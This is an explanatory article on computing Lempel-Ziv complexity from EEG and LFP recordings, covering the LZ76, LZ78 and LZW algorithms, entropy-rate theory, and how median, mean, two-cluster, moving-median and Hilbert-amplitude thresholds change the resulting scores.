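# How the choice of threshold and symbols affects Lempel-Ziv complexity in brain signals and artificial networks

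## How Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed from a recording

Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the distinct patterns in a string of symbols. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976, and their later work on the same idea became the basis of zip file compression. Strings with more repetition have lower counts and compress better. Researchers have applied the measure to brain recordings for more than twenty years, according to the tutorial *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which names epilepsy and depth of anaesthesia among the early subjects.

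Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed from a string of symbols, but a brain recording is a series of voltages, so it must first be converted into symbols. This step is called symbolization, or binarization when the only symbols are 0 and 1. The usual method is to choose a threshold and write 1 for every sample that reaches it and 0 for the rest. The outputs of the units in an artificial neural network are also real numbers, so they need the same conversion. Because the string depends on the threshold, two laboratories that choose different thresholds can report different complexities for the same recording.

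### The recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Most of the signal comes from synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another, on the dendrites (branching inputs) of pyramidal cells. *The role of electroencephalography in epilepsy research* explains that synaptic currents add up to a detectable field when a group of neurons is active at the same time. A local field potential (LFP) is recorded with a fine electrode inside the brain and mainly reflects the cells around the electrode. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* reports that LFP signals are typically ten times as large as EEG signals, because brain tissue and skull weaken the currents on their way to the scalp. *Dichotomy between extracellular signatures of active dendritic chemical synapses and gap junctions* points to further large contributions from ion channels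 in the dendrites. Both EEG and LFP signals are continuous sums over many cells, and they have no natural boundary between 0 and 1 like the presence or absence of a spike in a recording of a single neuron.

Much of the interest in waking, sleep and anaesthesia comes from theories of consciousness. In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) set out to test the view that the activity of a conscious brain is both integrated (its regions influence one another) and differentiated (they do not all do the same thing). On this view, loss of consciousness should make the activity less varied. There is also a more technical motive, which Abásolo, Simons and colleagues (2015) describe in *Lempel-Ziv complexity of cortical activity during sleep and waking in rats*. They note that conventional analyses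 of sleep concentrate on the signal's frequency and amplitude, and that its nonlinear dynamics are much less familiar.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is fairly consistently lower under anaesthesia and in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness. Schartner and colleagues re-analysed EEG from seven healthy volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia. In all seven, complexity was lower during loss of consciousness than during wakeful rest, and in six the means differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* reports that complexity is higher in waking and REM sleep than in non-REM sleep, and lower in the deepest non-REM stage than in the lightest.

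The link to consciousness is less clear. Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, concluded that the measure varies with sleep stage but does not seem to vary with dreaming. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, a study of rats, reports a clear drop in complexity under the anaesthetic sevoflurane but concludes that multichannel complexity does not correlate with level of consciousness. The drop also depends on which frequencies go into the string. In *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, another rat study, propofol lowered complexity in the broadband signal but had no significant effect on it between 65 and 175 Hz.

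### LZ76, step by step

The 1976 algorithm (LZ76) cuts a string into successive words. Each word is the shortest run of symbols, starting where the last word stopped, that has not occurred earlier in the string. The program takes one symbol, looks for it in what came before, and adds the next symbol for as long as it finds a match. *Signatures of Parkinson's disease in complexity of low-frequency fluctuations of postural sway* (Latka, Budrewicz and colleagues, 2017) specifies that the search covers everything up to the current position except the newest symbol, so an earlier copy may overlap the word being built.

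Take the 16-symbol string 0001101001000101.

| Word | Positions | Longest match found | Why the word ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | the first symbol is always a word |
| 001 | 2–4 | 00, at positions 1–2 | no 1 has occurred before |
| 10 | 5–6 | 1, at position 4 | no 10 has occurred before |
| 100 | 7–9 | 10, at positions 5–6 | no 100 has occurred before |
| 1000 | 10–13 | 100, at positions 7–9 | no 1000 has occurred before |
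| 101 | 14–16 | 101, at positions 5–7 | the string is over |

The parse is 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101, and the word count c is 6. The word 001 depends on the overlap rule, because the 00 at positions 2–3 matches the 00 at positions 1–2. The final 101 has appeared earlier in the string, but it counts as a word because the string ends there. A program that dropped unfinished words would return 5.

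Small differences of this kind get into software. Many programs follow a flowchart that Kaspar and Schuster published in 1987, and Latka and colleagues, who also used it, warn that it contains a typo.

### LZ78 and LZW

Lempel and Ziv published further algorithms in 1977 and 1978, and Terry Welch modified the 1978 version in 1984. The algorithms all have similar names but give different complexity values.

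LZ78 keeps a list of the words it has already cut and looks for matches only in that list. Each new word is the shortest one not yet on the list, as *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (2025) explains. LZ76 can copy a run of symbols from anywhere earlier in the string, even across the boundary between two words. Because LZ78 is limited to its list, it has to build up the opening zeros of the worked string piece by piece.

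LZW, Welch's version, starts with 0 and 1 in its dictionary. At each step it finds the longest dictionary entry that matches the upcoming symbols and outputs that entry's code. It then stores that entry plus the next symbol in the string as a new entry, and the next match begins with that symbol. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity Reference* (Ruffini, 2017) gives code for this procedure. Working through the procedure by hand on the same string produces the last row below.

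| Algorithm | Parse of 0001101001000101 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| LZ76 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 words |
| LZ78 | 0 · 00 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 7 phrases |
| LZW | 0 · 00 · 1 · 1 · 0 · 10 · 01 · 00 · 010 · 1 | 10 codes, 11 dictionary entries |

A paper that says only "Lempel-Ziv complexity" could be referring to the method in any of these rows, and its citation does not always show which. Schartner and colleagues cite the 1976 article for the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, but they ran an LZW routine from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming examples. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* found the same mixture in microstate research, where one group had used LZ76 and another the LZMA2 compressor from the 7-Zip program. Some papers do specify the variant. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, for example, uses the name LZ76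 explicitly to distinguish the routine from its successors.

The choice of Lempel-Ziv algorithm may matter little for a state contrast, meaning the difference in score between two conditions such as waking and anaesthesia. Schartner and colleagues tried several implementations on their data and got nearly identical outcomes. The choice matters more for the values themselves. *The complexity of clinically-normal sinus-rhythm ECGs is decreased in equine athletes* ran LZ76 and LZ78 on the same binary strings, made from the heartbeats of horses, and obtained different estimates. It is therefore safer to compare scores only when they come from the same algorithm.

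### What the count estimates

The word count has a precise meaning for very long strings. Entropy rate is the average new information per symbol, in bits, for someone who knows all the earlier symbols. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit, since the past is no help in guessing the next toss. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero. Ziv proved in 1978 that if a binary string of length N comes from a stationary ergodic source with entropy rate h, then as N goes to infinity

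c / (N / log2 N) → h

with probability one (strictly, it is the upper limit of the ratio that equals h). "Stationary" means that the statistical rules behind the string do not change over time. "Ergodic" means that one sufficiently long string shows everything typical of the source, so that there is no need to average over many strings.

Neither condition is guaranteed in a brain recording. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* warns against assuming that EEG is stationary. Real strings are also short. The worked string has N = 16, so N / log2 N is 4 and the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 bits per symbol, above the maximum of 1 for a source with two symbols. The estimate improves only slowly as strings get longer. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, found that the correction term in Lempel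 and Ziv's upper bound on the count shrinks to 0.1 for binary strings only at about 4 × 10^50 symbols. On ordinary data, the ratio is better treated as an index that rises and falls with the entropy rate than as the entropy rate itself, and Ruffini advises keeping string length constant when comparing datasets.

The sources disagree about whether the other algorithms are also linked to entropy rate. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* says that only LZ76 is closely related to it, and cites work on spike trains in which LZ78 was markedly biased. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* says that all the versions converge to the entropy rate under suitable scaling, and that LZ76 converges fastest. Ruffini also relates the length of the LZW code to entropy rate. These claims are compatible if the first is about strings of realistic length and the others are about the limit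 of infinite length.

The count therefore rises as a string becomes less repetitive, but it doesn't measure how richly organized the string is. Estevez-Rams and colleagues parsed the binary digits of π, the square root of 2 and the golden ratio. Beyond about a thousand symbols, they could not distinguish the counts from those of random strings, although a short program can generate every digit. Schartner and colleagues found that waking EEG scored lower than the same data in shuffled order, even though shuffling destroys whatever organization the recording had.

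Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, ask whether the measure adds much to a far simpler statistic, the correlation between each sample and the next. In simulated strings, complexity fell steadily as this correlation rose. In a resting EEG recording, closing the eyes raised the correlation and lowered the complexity. They had filtered the EEG to the 8–13 Hz band, which leaves something close to a regular oscillation, so the relation may well be looser in broadband signals. They do not claim that the two measures are equivalent, since a single correlation coefficient misses patterns that involve more than two samples. Still, a drop in complexity may only reflect a slower or smoother signal.

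### One channel or many

EEG recordings have many channels, from a handful to a few hundred, and there are two common ways to handle them.

There are two ways to compute Lempel-Ziv complexity from a recording with several channels. One is to make a string for each channel, count its words, and average the counts, as Montoya and colleagues did with 53 electrodes. The other is to combine the channels into one string by reading every channel at the first time point, then every channel at the second, and so on. For example, if channel A gives 0110 and channel B gives 0011, the pairs at the four time points are 00, 10, 11 and 01, so the combined string is 00101101. Schartner and colleagues used this method with 25 channels and ten-second segments at 250 samples per second, which gives 62,500 symbols per string. *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness* calls single-channel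 complexity "temporal" and multichannel complexity "spatiotemporal", and computes only the temporal kind because its recordings had few channels.

The score of the combined string can fall almost to zero while the average score of the single channels stays the same. Schartner and colleagues filled a table of 25 channels with random zeros and ones, then replaced the channels one after another with copies of channel 1. The combined string's score started at 1 and approached zero once all 25 channels were identical. The single-channel average would not have changed, because each channel was still random on its own. The combined score is therefore sensitive to channels that duplicate one another, but it does not measure integration. Schartner and colleagues acknowledge that a set of channels that each fluctuated chaotically in complete isolation would also score high.

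### From signal to string

So far the string has been taken as given. Here is an invented series of 16 samples:

1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 3, 7, 4, 2, 8, 3, 1, 4, 6, 2, 9

With a threshold of 5, the signal becomes 0001101001000101, the string from the worked example, which has six words. With a threshold of 3, it becomes 0011111101101101. LZ76 parses this as 0 · 01 · 111110 · 1101101, which is four words, a third fewer for the same signal.

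The treatment of ties, where a sample equals the threshold, can also affect the result. In the strings above, a sample at or above the threshold becomes 1, and two of the samples equal exactly 3. If only samples strictly above the threshold become 1, the threshold of 3 gives 0011101101001101 and a count of five. Ties are rare in finely measured voltages but common in data with many identical values, such as the output of a network unit that is often exactly zero.

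Any scheme for turning a signal into symbols determines which feature of the signal is kept, what fraction of the symbols are ones, and how often the symbols change.

Thresholding keeps only whether each sample is high or low. The string with threshold 5 no longer shows that one peak was 6 and another 9. A different scheme could record whether the signal is rising or falling, or whether its oscillation is currently strong or weak, but it would lose other information. Ruffini therefore describes binarization as lossy compression. He recommends keeping as much information as possible as a reasonable default, but adds that a scheme that discards more may reveal something relevant, and that the choice is ultimately empirical.

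The entropy rate of a binary string with a fraction p of ones cannot exceed the binary entropy H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p), which is 1 bit when half the symbols are ones and about 0.47 bits when a tenth are. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 raised p from 6/16 to 11/16. A very high or very low threshold makes one symbol rare, which lowers the count regardless of brain activity. Many studies try to correct for this by dividing the count by a reference value.

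Strings with the same p can differ in how often their symbols change. The strings 0000000011111111 and 0101010101010101 are both half ones, but the first changes once and the second changes at every step. LZ76 divides each into three words, since both are almost entirely repetition. Higher counts come from changes at unpredictable moments. Montoya and colleagues simulated strings in which half the symbols are ones in the long run and each symbol differs from the one before it with a fixed probability q, which makes the entropy rate H(q). This rate is 0.72 bits per symbol when q is 0.2, and 0.17 when q is 0.025 and the string changes about once in forty steps.

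## Median, mean and two-cluster thresholds on the raw signal

The thresholds of 5 and 3 in the last example were arbitrary. Researchers normally calculate the threshold from the recording, so that it suits the level and size of the voltages. They use the median, the mean, or the midpoint between two clusters of samples. The median is the most common choice. Aboy, Hornero and colleagues (2006), in *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure*, say it is popular because it is robust to outliers, and *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* describes a split at the median as standard practice.

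### How to calculate each threshold

The median is the middle value of the sorted samples, or the average of the two middle values when the number of samples is even. Abásolo and colleagues write 1 for each sample at or above the median and 0 for each sample below it. If no two samples are equal, an even number of samples gives exactly half ones, so p = 1/2 and H(p) = 1. With an odd number, the median is itself a sample and becomes a 1, so p is slightly above 1/2.

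Thresholding at the mean uses the same rule for writing symbols, but p is one half only if as many samples lie above the mean as below it. This is true of symmetric data, such as samples from a bell curve, but generally not of skewed data.

Two-cluster splitting uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts numbers into groups around movable centres. Abásolo and colleagues run it with two groups:

1. Calculate the mean m, and place one centre at m + 0.005m and the other at m − 0.005m.
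2. Write 1 for each sample that is closer to the first centre, and 0 for the rest.
3. Move each centre to the average of the samples in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

Two-cluster splitting assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, which is equivalent to a threshold halfway between the final cluster means. This threshold starts at the mean of all the samples in the first round, then moves away from it if the data are lopsided.

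This recipe can fail when the mean is exactly zero, because the two starting centres then coincide, every sample becomes 0, and one group has no members to average. Starting the centres a fixed distance apart avoids the problem. A negative mean swaps the labels, so 1 marks the low samples, but this doesn't change the LZ76 word count.

In the invented series of 16 samples, the mean is 71/16, or 4.44. The six samples above it average 7.5 and the ten below it average 2.6, so the two-cluster threshold moves to the midpoint, 5.05. No sample changes group at this new threshold, so the algorithm stops.

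| Threshold | Value | Fraction of ones p | Word count c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 9/16 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.44 | 6/16 | 6 |
| Two-cluster | 5.05 | 6/16 | 6 |

The median does not give p = 1/2 here because three samples equal the median, 4. If only samples strictly above the median become ones, p falls to 6/16 and the string is the same as for the other two thresholds.

### Skewed data and outliers

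Exponentially distributed data, for example, are skewed, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. If their mean is 1, the chance that a sample exceeds the mean is 1/e, or about 0.37. The two-cluster threshold t lies halfway between the average of the samples above it, t + 1, and the average of the samples below it, 1 − t/(e^t − 1), so t is about 1.59.

| Threshold on exponential data with mean 1 | Value | p | H(p) |
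|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Two-cluster | 1.59 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Even for independent draws, which are as unpredictable as data can be, a two-cluster threshold limits the entropy rate to 0.73 bits per symbol, below the binary maximum of 1. Thresholding at the mean lowers the rate by only 0.05 bits from that maximum, which may be too little to notice in a real study.

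Outliers can have a larger effect. Suppose the final 9 in the invented series becomes 90, as might happen if an electrode briefly loses contact. The median is still 4 and its string does not change, but the mean rises to 9.5 and the two-cluster threshold to 47. Both now give fifteen zeros followed by a single 1, so the variation among the first fifteen samples is lost and LZ76 parses the string into only two words.

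The median can still be the wrong choice for some signals. Suppose a signal stays near 0 for nine tenths of the time and jumps to about 10 for the remaining tenth, with a little noise at both levels. Two-cluster splitting puts the threshold near 5, so the ones mark the jumps. The median lies within the noise around 0 and makes half the symbols ones, so four out of five ones mark noise. If we care about the jumps, the median string's higher complexity is misleading.

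Multiplying the signal by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes all three thresholds in the same way, so the string stays the same (apart from the zero-mean failure in the k-means recipe). The score therefore doesn't depend on amplifier gain or the overall size of the brain signal, and the large voltages of deep sleep cannot change it simply by being large. The median's string also stays the same under any transformation that preserves the ranking of the sample values, such as taking the logarithm of positive values. Such a transformation can change the strings produced by the mean and the two-cluster threshold, because it can alter the skew.

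For fairly symmetric signals, the choice among the three thresholds should matter little on average. Abásolo and colleagues found nearly identical average scores in rats with median and k-means thresholds. *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025), a functional MRI study, reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between regional results from mean and median thresholds.

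### What a median threshold keeps of a Gaussian signal

In a Gaussian signal, any set of samples follows a joint bell-curve distribution. This is a rough model of EEG, but it allows an exact calculation of what information thresholding preserves. If the signal's mean is zero, its median is too, and the string records only the sign of each sample. *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025) binarizes EEG by sign and describes the result as coarse phase information without amplitude. For an oscillation, the string shows whether the signal is in the upper or lower half of its cycle but not how large the cycle is.

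Let X and Y be two successive samples, scaled to have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then Y can take the form

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a Gaussian variable independent of X. Now treat X and Z as the coordinates of a point in a plane. Because they are independent and have equal variance, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X changes sign across one line through the origin, and Y changes sign across another. The angle between these lines is arccos ρ. X and Y have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges between the lines, and together the wedges occupy 2 arccos ρ out of the full circle of 2π. Therefore

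probability that the symbol changes = arccos(ρ) / π

*Number of Sign Changes* (2019) derives the same expression for a first-order autoregressive signal, in which each sample is a fixed multiple of the previous one, plus new noise.

The correlation between successive symbols is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. This works out as

correlation of the symbols = (2/π) arcsin ρ

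*A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020) calls this the arcsine law, or Van Vleck's formula. It applies to samples any distance apart, so it converts the signal's whole autocorrelation function (its correlation with shifted copies of itself) into the string's.

| Correlation ρ of successive samples | Correlation of successive symbols | Probability of a change | Maximum entropy rate, bits per symbol |
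|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The last column is the binary entropy of the probability of a change, which measures how uncertain the next symbol is when only the current one is known. Knowing earlier symbols can reduce this uncertainty but cannot increase it, so the column gives an upper bound on the entropy rate. The true rate can be much lower, as in a nearly regular oscillation, which changes sign at predictable moments.

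The threshold discards little information in this case. Each value of the symbols' correlation corresponds to only one ρ, so one can recover the original signal's correlations from a long enough string. *VAR estimators using binary measurements* (2020) proves that this also works for nonzero thresholds. The variance and autocorrelation function fully specify a stationary Gaussian signal with a mean of zero, so a median threshold loses only the variance. Most of the information is lost afterwards, when Lempel-Ziv complexity reduces the string to a single count.

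### Autocorrelation as an explanation of the score

If the string depends so heavily on autocorrelation, the word count might add little information beyond it. Montoya and colleagues make a similar argument for EEG. They note that autocorrelation is trivial to compute, needs no threshold and is easier to relate to physiology, and they recommend judging any complexity score against it.

Their first test used the simulated strings from the previous section. These are Markov chains, so the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. If successive symbols have correlation ρ, the probability of a change is (1 − ρ)/2. They varied ρ between 0.6 and 0.95 and averaged 64 strings at each value. Complexity followed the theoretical entropy rate H((1 − ρ)/2) but stayed above it because the strings were finite.

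The second test used random Cantor sets. A program splits an interval in half, keeps each half with probability P, and repeats this on every half that survives. The resulting string has clusters of ones separated by gaps of many different lengths. A higher P gave more autocorrelation and less complexity, though the relation was less linear. This test is harder to interpret because P also changes the expected fraction of ones, which is P^n after n rounds of splitting. With P = 0.9 and 22 rounds, only about a tenth of the symbols are ones, which alone would limit the entropy rate to about 0.47 bits. The Markov chains avoid this problem because half their symbols are ones in the long run.

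Montoya and colleagues chose both kinds of string because they were already binary and needed no threshold, so neither test provides evidence about thresholds. Applying the Markov formula to a recording requires ρ, the correlation between symbols, rather than the correlation between voltages usually used in EEG research. For a Gaussian signal with a voltage correlation of 0.9, a median threshold gives a symbol correlation of only 0.71, and the formula gives a maximum of 0.59 bits per symbol. Putting 0.9 straight into the formula would give 0.29 bits.

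Montoya and colleagues used a median threshold on two EEG datasets. The first had 1,632 single trials from 51 people looking at pictures of happy faces. Within each participant's data, trials with higher autocorrelation had lower complexity, and the relation was nearly linear both before the picture appeared and during the response to it. The second dataset was the resting recording from one participant with eyes open and closed.

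For a median threshold and a roughly Gaussian signal, the arcsine law predicts the direction of this relation, since a higher correlation means fewer changes of symbol. The 8–13 Hz filter probably makes the relation tighter. A pure sine sampled every 2 milliseconds has a correlation between successive samples of 0.995 at 8 Hz and 0.987 at 13 Hz. In a band this narrow, the correlation and the rate at which the signal crosses its median both depend mainly on the dominant frequency. The EEG results are evidence that complexity and autocorrelation overlap under one particular threshold and filter, but they don't show what would happen with a threshold that also lets p vary between conditions.

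Signals with the same autocorrelation function can still differ in complexity under a median threshold. In *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv*, Nagarajan, Szczepanski and Wajnryb simulated two signals with the same equation, in which each sample was 0.8 times the previous sample, minus 0.5 times the one before that, plus a random shock. The shocks were Gaussian in one signal and log-normal (strongly skewed) in the other, which leaves the autocorrelation function unchanged. Across 100 simulations of each, complexity was significantly lower with the skewed shocks. The median threshold made half the symbols ones in both signals, so the fraction of ones cannot explain the difference. The skewed signal has occasional large shocks, and the similar-looking decay after each of them may produce more repetition.

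### Frequency and amplitude modulation

Aboy and colleagues had asked a similar question twenty years earlier, when they tried to express Lempel-Ziv complexity in standard signal-processing terms. They built artificial signals, binarized them and calculated complexity in overlapping 10-second windows.

Their main finding was that noise with a narrower bandwidth, or range of frequencies, had lower complexity. White noise, which contains all frequencies equally, scored about 1, while noise with narrower bandwidths scored about 0.8 and 0.5. This agrees with the theory of Gaussian signals. *A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* gives the average number of zero crossings per second as β/π, where β is the root-mean-square bandwidth in radians per second. A signal with a wider band therefore crosses the threshold more often, and because it is noise, the crossings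 are irregular.

Making white noise stronger did not change its score, as expected when the threshold scales with the signal. Uniformly distributed white noise scored the same as Gaussian white noise, because a median threshold turns any series of independent samples into the equivalent of coin tosses.

Aboy and colleagues obtained their controversial results from regular signals. One was a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rose steadily from 0.5 to 5 Hz over 40 seconds. Complexity rose with the frequency, but it did not increase when they modulated the chirp's amplitude with a second sine wave. It also did not change when they raised the number of frequency components in a periodic signal from one to seven. They concluded that the measure reflects frequency and bandwidth but not amplitude modulation or the number of harmonics (components at whole multiples of the basic frequency).

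Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'*, rejected all three claims about regular signals. They pointed out that the signals with several harmonics produced the same binary string as a pure sine, so the algorithm could not distinguish them. They then built a signal with the same number of harmonics but with amplitudes chosen so that the extra components changed the string, and complexity rose. The modulated and unmodulated chirps had also produced identical strings, and a modulation that changed the string gave a higher score throughout.

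A little trigonometry shows how harmonics can disappear. Take a sine wave and add a third harmonic of relative size a:

sin t + a sin 3t = sin t · (1 + 3a − 4a sin² t)

As long as a is positive and less than 1, the bracket is positive, so the sum always has the same sign as sin t. The shape of the wave changes considerably, but a threshold at zero gives the same string. This third harmonic adds new crossings only when it is larger than the original wave. Other harmonics have different limits. A second harmonic gives sin t + a sin 2t = sin t · (1 + 2a cos t), which has new crossings as soon as a exceeds 1/2. Amplitude modulation also leaves the string unchanged if the modulating wave stays positive, because multiplying a signal by a positive number cannot change its sign. If the modulating wave goes negative, or if the threshold is off-centre, the string and its complexity can change.

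The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the algorithm. Aboy and colleagues were right about the outcome for their signals but generalized too far. Balasubramanian and colleagues showed that complexity can respond to harmonics and modulation, but only when these move the signal across the threshold. They blamed the restriction to two symbols and suggested using more levels.

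Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that complexity rose with frequency in a chirp from 0.1 to 1 Hz, but they found no clear trend from 5 to 50 Hz. The original chirp covered 0.5 to 5 Hz, so the later results limit the claim that complexity rises with frequency but don't contradict the original measurement. The use of a chirp also matters. Aboy and colleagues noted that periodic signals of constant frequency scored much lower, presumably because they repeat the same pattern. In a chirp, each cycle is slightly shorter than the last, which keeps producing new runs of symbols. At high frequencies the runs last only a few samples, so fewer lengths are possible, which may be why the trend levels off.

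### Fast rhythms on slow waves

The problem with harmonics is worse in EEG, where slow waves are often much larger than the fast rhythms on top of them. Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues (2015) argued in *Multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity for EEG measures* that the usual median threshold therefore neglects rapid rhythms.

If a signal is the sum of a slow sine wave (1 Hz, amplitude 1) and a fast one (20 Hz, amplitude 0.2), its median is zero. The fast wave can affect a symbol only when the slow wave is between −0.2 and 0.2, because otherwise the fast wave is too small to push the sum across zero. The slow wave is in this range for (2/π) arcsin 0.2, or about 13 per cent, of the time. Removing the fast wave would not change the symbols during the other 87 per cent.

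Deep sleep and many kinds of anaesthesia bring large slow waves. If such a wave appears while the fast activity stays unchanged, a median threshold gives longer runs of identical symbols and usually a lower score. A researcher comparing states could easily mistake this for a loss of variety in the fast activity. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* acknowledges that a mean or median threshold may bias the score towards low frequencies, but still uses a median.

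One remedy is to filter out the slow waves before binarization. Aboy and colleagues removed everything below 0.5 Hz from recordings of pressure inside the skull. Another is to binarize the differences between consecutive samples, writing 1 when the signal rises. *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* includes this scheme. In the example above, the slow wave is never steeper than 6.3 units per second, while the fast wave reaches 25, so the fast wave determines most of the symbols. However, taking differences also amplifies high-frequency noise.

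### Moving-median thresholds

Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues proposed to let the threshold follow the slow waves. They called the result multiscale Lempel-Ziv complexity. Ibáñez-Molina, Lozano and colleagues (2018), in *EEG Multiscale Complexity in Schizophrenia During Picture Naming*, give the procedure in detail:

1. Choose an odd window width w, in samples.
2. For each sample, take the median of the w samples centred on it. This is the threshold for that sample alone.
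3. Write 1 if the sample is at or above its own threshold, and 0 if it is below.
4. Count the words in the string and divide by n / log2 n, where n is its length.
5. Repeat with other widths, which gives one score per width.

A window has to cover about one cycle of a rhythm to capture it. At 1,000 samples per second, that is about 1,000 samples for a 1 Hz rhythm and 100 for a 10 Hz rhythm. In the two-sine-wave example, at 200 samples per second, a window of 11 samples is slightly longer than one cycle of the fast wave, so the moving median roughly traces the slow wave and the symbols change with the fast one.

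Yeh and Shi (2018), in *Generalized multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity of cyclic alternating pattern during sleep*, argued that this method also neglects rapid rhythms, and tested this by adding different amounts of white noise to simulated signals. Their generalized version uses two moving medians. The first has a short window and smooths the signal, which suppresses frequencies above the range of interest. The second has a longer window and serves as the threshold, and comparing the smoothed signal with it removes frequencies below that range. Each pair of windows therefore works like a crude band-pass filter.

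Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, used this version with 20 pairs of windows on EEG at 200 samples per second. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Centre frequency | Smoothing window | Threshold window | Approximate band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Hz | 167 samples | 251 samples | 0.8–1.2 Hz |
| 3.4 Hz | 49 samples | 73 samples | 2.7–4.1 Hz |
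| 9.5 Hz | 17 samples | 27 samples | 7.4–11.8 Hz |
| 28.6 Hz | 5 samples | 9 samples | 22.2–40.0 Hz |

Their participants were 35 children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder in which the EEG has very large slow waves even when the child is awake. A single median threshold would suit such recordings poorly, because slow waves would dominate the string during both wakefulness and sleep. With the moving medians, complexity was higher in wakefulness, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the power of the slow waves. Yeh and Shi applied the method to recurring bursts of activity in sleep EEG and report that it distinguished types of burst more consistently across timescales than signal power did.

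The improvement has several drawbacks. It produces many scores instead of one, which makes a chance result more likely. Frohlich and colleagues therefore needed a permutation test across channels and timescales, followed by a correction for eight separate tests. The window widths depend on the sampling rate, so the researchers first had to resample all recordings to 200 samples per second. Samples near the ends of a recording also lack a complete window. A 251-sample window at that rate leaves out 0.6 seconds at each end, a substantial loss from a segment of a few seconds.

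Conclusions can also depend on the window width. The 2018 study compared 18 patients with schizophrenia and 17 healthy people. At rest, the ordinary median threshold gave higher complexity in patients in the right frontal region. With windows of 21 to 101 samples, which correspond to frequencies above about 10 Hz, the difference appeared in the left and right temporal-parietal regions. Windows for 5 to 8 Hz showed no difference at rest. The groups might differ only in fast rhythms, as Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues suggest. But the sample was small, several results were close to the usual limit of statistical significance, and the researchers called for replication.

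A moving median also creates ties, which is a less obvious problem. The window includes the sample being compared with it, and that sample is sometimes the median. With independent samples this happens once in w times. With a smooth signal it happens far more often, because the middle sample of any steadily rising or falling stretch is the median of that stretch. For a clean 10 Hz sine at 1,000 samples per second and a window of 21, more than four fifths of the samples equal their own threshold. Under the "at or above" rule these ties all become ones, and only the nine or ten samples around each trough become zeros. Under "strictly above", p drops from about 0.9 to about 0.1. Using two moving medians does not solve this, since both windows have the same median on a long enough rising stretch.

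Real EEG is rougher than a sine, and windows as long as a full cycle largely avoid the problem for that rhythm. But a moving median still does not guarantee the even split that makes the ordinary median attractive. If p differs between waking and sleep at a given window width, the tie rule could account for part of the difference in complexity between the two states. Studies that use short windows should therefore report p for each condition or check that the difference in complexity is the same under both tie rules.

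## Thresholds on the Hilbert amplitude

Many studies of consciousness apply the threshold to the Hilbert amplitude instead of the voltage. The Hilbert amplitude measures how strongly a channel is oscillating at each moment. Many papers call it the envelope because its curve runs along the peaks of an oscillation.

### From voltage to amplitude

The calculation pairs the recorded signal x with a second signal y, its Hilbert transform. The transform delays every frequency component of x by a quarter of a cycle, so a cosine becomes a sine of the same size. Together the two form the analytic signal

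z(t) = x(t) + i·y(t)

At each moment, z is the point (x, y) in a plane. For a steady oscillation, this point moves around a circle. The point's distance from the origin is the Hilbert amplitude, and its direction is the phase, or position within the cycle.

In practice a program works on one segment of one channel at a time:

1. Subtract the mean from the segment, and usually any linear trend.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the segment down into components with positive and negative frequencies.
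3. Set the negative-frequency components to zero and double the positive ones.
4. Transform back. The result is z, with x as its real part and y as its imaginary part.
5. Calculate the amplitude a = √(x² + y²) at each sample.
6. Average a over the segment, and write 1 for each sample whose amplitude reaches that average.

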